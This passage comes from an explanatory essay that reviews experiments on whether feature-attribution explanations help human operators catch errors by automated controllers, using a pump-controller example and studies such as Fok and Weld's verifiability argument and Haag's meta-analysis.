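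Winikoff analysed 104 people's responses to six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person saw full explanations, contrastive ones like the two-item answer, or none. In two of the scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones.

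Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex, although people who saw them were no more likely to complain about the level of detail. In the two scenarios where full explanations lowered confidence, people preferred them to contrastive ones when they could compare both. The study measured confidence in the system, not whether people could tell right actions from wrong ones. Lower confidence would be an improvement if a long explanation revealed a real weakness, but it would lead to needless overrides if the explanation only confused people.

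An earlier experiment shows how reading explanations can hinder someone who is also busy with other work. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had 30 people build a house in the game Minecraft with help from a robot that collected materials. Each person built it once with no explanation of the robot's behaviour, once with a short phrase about what it was doing, and once with a diagram of its decision rules.

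The researchers divided participants into 13 novices and 17 experts based on how fast they had built the house alone. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the diagram did not speed them up. Experts took longer with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the screen showed both the robot's rules and its guesses about what they were doing than when it showed only the rules.

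When 48 other people only watched the game, both kinds of explanation helped them understand the robot, and the diagram also helped them predict what it would do next. The experts probably already knew enough about the game to work well with the robot, so looking at the explanations mostly took time away from building. The robot always cooperated and nobody had to catch its mistakes, so an experienced supervisor might still benefit from an explanation on the rare occasion when a controller goes wrong.

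### Minutes of reading for each error caught

The time spent reading explanations can add up quickly. Suppose a controller makes 40 decisions an hour and the operator spends 20 seconds reading the explanation of each, which takes about 13 minutes of every hour. Suppose also that 5% of the decisions are wrong, or two an hour, and that the operator catches 50% of these errors without explanations and 60% with them.

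The explanations then help the operator catch 0.2 more errors an hour, or one every five hours. In those five hours, the operator spends 67 minutes reading. The general formula is

reading time per additional error caught = t / (p × g)

where t is the reading time per decision, p is the share of decisions that are wrong, and g is the gain in detection. Here it gives 20 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 4,000 seconds. The number of decisions per hour drops out, although it still determines how much of the shift goes into reading. A more reliable controller makes each catch more expensive. If only 1% of decisions were wrong, the operator would read for more than five and a half hours to catch one more error.

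Whether 67 minutes is too much depends on the error. It would be too much if the error only made a pump run needlessly for an hour, but worthwhile if the error could destroy the machinery the pump cools. The calculation also leaves out needless overrides. The controller makes 190 correct decisions in five hours, so if the explanations raised the share of these that the operator overrides by one percentage point, the operator would make about two more needless overrides for the one additional error caught.

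Designers could reduce the reading in several ways. The table assumes that an explanation still improves detection by ten percentage points whenever the operator reads it:

| Display | Reading per hour | Additional errors caught per hour | Reading per additional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list for every decision | 13 minutes | 0.20 | 67 minutes |
| Shorter list for every decision | 9 minutes | 0.20 | 47 minutes |
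| Full list on request | 3 minutes | 0.10 | 33 minutes |
| Full list for doubtful decisions only | 3 minutes | 0.12 | 22 minutes |

If Abdul and colleagues' estimate applied here, cutting a chart from 12 bars to four would reduce reading time from 20 seconds to 14. The shorter chart would be more efficient if it kept at least 70% of the gain in detection, but it might keep less than that if the cut removed the opposing features.

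Grouping related features is an alternative to dropping them. Sanneman and colleagues studied explanations of how a robot scores different situations, using a method that merges situations with similar scores and lets the designer set how much detail to give up for simplicity. People reported more workload when explanations were more complex, and understood less when explanations lost more information about the scores. Grouping signed attributions can also hide a conflict that the operator should see. For example, combining the pump's load forecast (+0.15) and electricity price (−0.20) into one item called "grid conditions" would leave one small bar of −0.05.

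Comparing an option with just one alternative can also shorten the list of factors without hiding those that count against it. If expensive electricity lowers the scores for half speed and full speed equally, it doesn't affect the choice between them and can be left out. In computer-generated examples, Winikoff found that these contrastive explanations stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew beyond ten items.

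**Explanations on request.** The table assumes that the operator opens ten explanations an hour and that these include half of the errors. If the operator chose decisions at random, each additional error caught would again take 67 minutes of reading. People are more likely to ask when a decision surprises them, but they might have caught many of those errors anyway, and they may not ask about the errors that most need an explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* proposes letting people choose whether to see explanations but does not test this. Evidence on request brought no clear benefit in Kornowicz's experiment.

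**Explanations for doubtful decisions.** The software chooses which decisions to explain, for instance those where the score is close to the threshold or two sensors disagree. The table is based on the assumption that it flags eight decisions an hour and that these include 60% of the errors. Showing explanations selectively may also keep people reading them, as it seemed to when Srinivasan and Thomason showed counter-explanations only when trust was high.

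The weakness is in the other 32 decisions, which contain 0.8 errors an hour. The operator may take the lack of an explanation to mean that nothing is wrong. If detection among these decisions fell from 50% to 35%, the operator would miss 0.12 more errors an hour, which would cancel the whole benefit. A jammed sensor could easily cause such an error.

These changes all save reading time, but none makes the explanation better at exposing errors. In the maze experiments, the most effective change was marking the mistake itself. The nearest equivalent for the pump would be to put the second thermometer's reading next to the temperature bar and highlight any disagreement. Suppose this added two seconds of reading to every decision but raised detection to 80%. The operator would catch 0.6 more errors an hour than without explanations, and each additional catch would take 24 minutes of reading.

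## Why an explanation can make a wrong decision more convincing

The temperature bar shows how much weight the controller gave the thermometer's reading. It does not show whether the thermometer works or whether the reading deserved that weight, so a second thermometer would help the pump operator. An explanation can therefore describe the controller accurately and still make a wrong decision seem justified.

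### An accurate chart of a wrong decision

Suppose the plant's temperature sensor is stuck at 10 degrees above average, but the water is at its average temperature. As in the earlier example, a heavy load is coming and electricity is expensive.

| | With the stuck sensor | With a working sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Water temperature | +0.35 | 0 |
| Load forecast | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Electricity price | −0.20 | −0.20 |
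| Score (baseline 0.40) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Decision (threshold 0.50) | Start the pump | Leave it off |

The decision to start the pump is wrong, but the numbers beside it correctly describe how the controller reached its score. The operator would see the same chart on a day when the water really was warm. The load forecast also looks more important than it should, because the controller adds to the score when warm water and a heavy load occur together. The opposing bar for the electricity price is no help, because it is the same length whether or not the sensor works.

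A larger sensor fault makes the chart even more convincing. If the sensor were stuck at 20 degrees above average, the temperature's attribution would be +0.65 and the score would be 1.00, twice the threshold.

Attributions can hide a bad weighting in the same way. Suppose engineers trained the controller on records from before the plant replaced its heat exchangers, and each extra degree now matters much less. The temperature bar would be too long in every chart, and the operator would have no correct chart to compare it with.

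### Explanations with nothing in them

The mere presence of an explanation may make people trust a decision more. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites several experiments in which this happened, in one case regardless of how good the explanation was.

Researchers can test whether people use the content of an explanation by comparing real attributions with random ones, much as a drug trial compares a medicine with a placebo. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) did this with 796 people recruited online. Each person saw ten pairs of bar charts explaining how two models had predicted the price of an Airbnb listing. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants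 had to use the charts to identify the more accurate model.

| Bars shown | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Weights of a simple linear model (ridge regression) | 55.1% | 46.7% |

Random bars contain no information, so a score of 60.2% with this placebo looks odd. Dinu and colleagues suggest that people ignored the bars and, against the instructions, chose the model with the lower error figure on the screen. That rule gives the right answer for five of the ten pairs in the first version and six in the second, which is almost exactly how well people did.

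The result for ridge regression is more worrying. In the version with 27 features, people did worse with these genuine weights than with meaningless bars, perhaps because the weights led them to the wrong model. The experiment shows that genuine attributions can be little more useful than random ones, and sometimes less useful. It did not measure trust, and nobody had to accept or override a decision, so it does not show that random bars make people trust a system.

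### Reading too much into a chart

An explanation can also mislead people about things it doesn't cover. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people in the United Kingdom four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of chronic disease. For each one, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer".

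One explanation was a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model as a whole. The bars had no signs, so they did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. For example, people could not tell from this chart whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk.

The first column below gives the reported results. In the second column, only the figure for the suggested change is a reported average, and the other figures follow from the researchers' regression results.

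| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Map of predictions as two features vary | 85% | About 24% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Smallest change that would alter the prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | 50% | About 27% |

Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time. People were least likely to recognize the limits of the two explanations they understood best. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't when the explanation settled the question, but when it left the question open, those who drew a conclusion anyway were more confident than those who didn't. Someone who feels sure of what a chart means may therefore have read it correctly, or may be wrong about what it leaves out.

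Some participants may not have used the chart, since it is common knowledge that being overweight is unhealthy. People may also hesitate to tick "cannot infer" on a questionnaire. But Collaris and colleagues found the same tendency with signed SHAP plots of house prices.

The most dangerous way to misread the pump's explanation is to assume that a long temperature bar means the water is warm. The bar shows only that the controller received a high reading. The earlier template sentence, that the pump should start "because the water is warm", contains the same mistake. A safer wording would be "because the temperature sensor reads 10 degrees above average", which at least reminds the operator that there is a sensor to check.

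### One feature takes over

A list of features draws attention to some facts and away from others. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on this effect at a public employment service in the European Union. Counsellors there judge how likely each new jobseeker is to stay unemployed for a year or more. A program rated the risk as low, medium or high, and the counsellor could keep the rating or change it. The 77 counsellors at three job centres saw only the rating and the score behind it. The 79 counsellors at three other centres also saw six features selected with SHAP.

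When the program rated the risk as high, the explanation listed six features that had raised the rating and none that had lowered it. Sometimes one of the six was a college education, although the counsellors tended to believe that education protects people against long unemployment. Wan and colleagues inferred this belief from how counsellors who saw no explanations changed the ratings.

The analysis covered 5,728 cases with a high rating. Counsellors with explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those without when education was not among the six features, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. The researchers suggest that the surprising feature drew attention away from everything else about the jobseeker, although they did not measure attention directly.

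Most of the additional harm came from counsellors changing the rating, so the main problem was under-reliance. But counsellors who kept the rating were 0.17 points more confident on a five-point scale when education was on the list, with no sign that they were correct more often. The same list seems to have led some counsellors to override the rating wrongly and reassured others without good reason.

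The researchers assigned whole job centres, not individual counsellors, to each version. Each version had only three centres, so some of the difference could come from the centres themselves. The counsellors also never learned how their cases turned out, so they could not discover that the program might be right about education.

An operator in the control room who thinks the load forecast is useless might spend the available time objecting to its bar in the attribution chart and never ask whether the temperature reading is right.

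### More confidence without better decisions

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and confidence. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. The screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley values and the main reasons in words.

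The researchers kept the display the same and varied only how the software filled in missing features when it calculated the attributions. They compared eight methods with reviews that had no explanation. The table gives results for four of the methods as odds ratios, where 1 means the same odds as with no explanation.

| Missing features come from | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
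| Past cases that resemble this one (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 |
| Altered cases that would get a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| The average of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Past cases in general | 0.76 | 1.11 |

None of the eight methods significantly changed accuracy, but the first three in the table clearly raised confidence. For example, if analysts felt strongly confident in half of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 61%.

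The conditional method had the largest effect on confidence. It can also credit an input the controller ignores, as the road-sign car showed, so the extra confidence doesn't seem to have come from a more accurate picture of what the model was using. Standard technical tests of attributions, such as whether removing the top features changes the output, did not predict how clear people found the explanations or how confident they felt.

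The finding on accuracy is less precise than it looks. For the conditional method, the margin of error on the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44, so analysts who were right 80% of the time without an explanation could be right anywhere from 73% to 85% of the time with one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice uncritically, but they did not report how often people accepted wrong predictions. Higher confidence is a warning sign because a confident supervisor may see less need to check.

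In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues counted how often people followed wrong advice in a situation like the stuck sensor. Two hundred people judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with a program's answer. About half of them also saw SHAP values. The program was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong half the time.

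People who found the program more transparent also considered it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with either attitude were more likely to give up a right answer for the program's wrong one. Among people who trusted the program equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent made this mistake less often. But the harmful effects of trust and perceived responsibility were larger, so overall, people who found the program more transparent made the mistake more often.

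Operators may check an automated system less because they feel less responsible for the outcome, as well as because they trust the system too much. An operator who considers the pump the controller's responsibility has less reason to walk over and read a second thermometer, even without thinking especially highly of the controller.

However, the study doesn't show that SHAP values caused these mistakes. Seeing them made the program seem only slightly more transparent to people. The correlation between seeing them and wrongly changing one's answer was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. Participants also rated the program after finishing all the tasks, so someone who had followed its advice several times might have called it competent to justify having done so.

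### Whether the supervisor can check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a solution that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a marked route through a maze. A person can accept the routes that work and has to solve only the remaining mazes.

Explanations that let people tell when a system is right can make even a poor system useful. In one example, a program that names objects in pictures is right only 10% of the time, but people can always tell when it is. A person who would be right 80% of the time without the program accepts its answer in that 10% of cases and gets 80% of the rest right, for a total of 82%.

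Feature attributions rarely allow this kind of check, and Fok and Weld describe two ways they fail. The first is to give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. In their example, a program classes a film review as positive. The review begins by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The second is to give a bad reason for a correct answer, which may lead a person who notices the bad reason to reject the answer.

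At the cooling plant, the stuck sensor gives a plausible reason for a wrong decision. But checking the sensor tests only one reason for the decision, so finding a fault doesn't show that the decision is wrong. Suppose the sensor reads 10 degrees above average when the water is really 8 degrees above. The controller's score with the true temperature would be at least 0.54, so starting the pump is still right, and an operator who overrides the decision because of the faulty sensor makes a mistake.

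How much an operator gains from the attributions depends on what else they can see. Suppose first that there is no other way to check the temperature. The chart looks the same whether the sensor is working or stuck, so the operator will accept right and wrong decisions equally often. The chart can change only how often they accept decisions in general. In an invented example, the operator judges 100 decisions to start the pump, and the sensor is stuck in 10 of them:

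| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all decisions accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Right decisions accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 85.5 |
| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 10 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 74 | 86 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises by 12 percentage points although the operator has learned nothing about the sensor and catches fewer of its faults.

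Suppose there is a second thermometer. The chart shows that the decision depended mainly on temperature, so the operator knows to check the first thermometer's reading against the other one. Narrowing the search this way saves little effort with three inputs, but it could save a lot with the ore crusher's 22. A display that highlighted any disagreement between the two thermometers would reveal the fault without attributions. Fok and Weld similarly argue that, for a single decision, it matters more that people can verify an answer than that the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached it.

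Many real cases lie between these two. An operator may know that the day is cold, or notice that the reading has not changed for six hours. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree. They expect a route marked for only 90% of the way through a maze would still help, because it leaves little to work out.

They also question whether a supervisor who cannot check a decision should count as over-relying. In their view, relying on a system is appropriate whenever it can be expected to do better than the person, even if a particular answer is wrong. By this standard, an operator without a second thermometer should go by the controller's record, and one who accepted the decision based on the stuck sensor would have been unlucky but would not have misjudged. That seems fair to the operator, but the plant still suffers the consequences of the error, and the remedy is to install another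 sensor.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments to support their argument. They looked for cases where people and an AI system together did better than either alone.

| | Number of results | People and AI together did better than either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 5 |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 24 | 3, but the AI's answers and confidence scores also achieved this without explanations |

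The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. A stricter test would have people rate how easily they could check each answer, and only then measure performance. The standard of success is also high, since an explanation that helped people catch some errors would not meet it if the system alone still did better.

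### Factory workers who caught more errors

A later experiment with factory workers found a large benefit. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Beside each board, the workers saw a picture of a faultless one and a quality score from an AI system. One group also saw a heat map marking where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, using a score with or without a heat map.

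| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heat map | X-rays: score only | X-rays: with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty and faultless items, so nobody can score well by approving everything. The d′ values are again rough. In the factory, the heat map made workers much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, and they still took only about five seconds per board. The radiologists also became more accurate, but mainly because they accepted more of the system's predictions, and they overruled fewer of the wrong ones.

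The results for wrong predictions depend on very few pictures. The system's accuracy implies that it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards and 5 of the 50 X-rays. For radiologists, the difference is therefore about a third of an X-ray per person, and the study reports no statistical test of it.

The factory workers may have benefited more because their heat maps were easier to verify. A worker can compare the marked spot with the picture of the faultless board and see that a component is missing. A radiologist can also look at the marked area, but must still judge whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Senoner and colleagues did not test this idea, but it fits their finding that people recruited online, with no experience of the factory's products, gained almost as much from the heat maps as the workers did (6.3 percentage points of balanced accuracy, compared with 7.7).

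The factory's heat maps also differed from a chart of Shapley values in that they marked the suspected fault itself. Drawing attention to one place helped here because it was usually the right place to look.

### The average effect of explanations

Results as good as the factory's are unusual. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between predefined answers. AI support with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with the same kind of support without explanations. If people's accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, the smaller improvement would be about one point.

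The gain was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, for instance because they did not explain how they had assigned people to groups or had excluded many participants from the analysis:

| Risk of bias | Added effect of explanations (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

The effect in the low-risk studies was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Feature attributions had an average effect of 0.11 but were not significantly better than explanations based on examples or on changes that would alter the answer.

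These averages measure only the share of correct decisions, so they would count the invented operator without a second thermometer as a success.

Few of the comparisons behind the average seem to show large effects in either direction. When Haag removed five unusual results from the 68 comparisons of AI support with and without explanations, the rest varied little more than expected by chance. This is roughly what Fok and Weld would predict if explanations seldom let people check an answer. Haag did not classify the studies by whether they allowed this check, so the meta-analysis cannot confirm that explanation.
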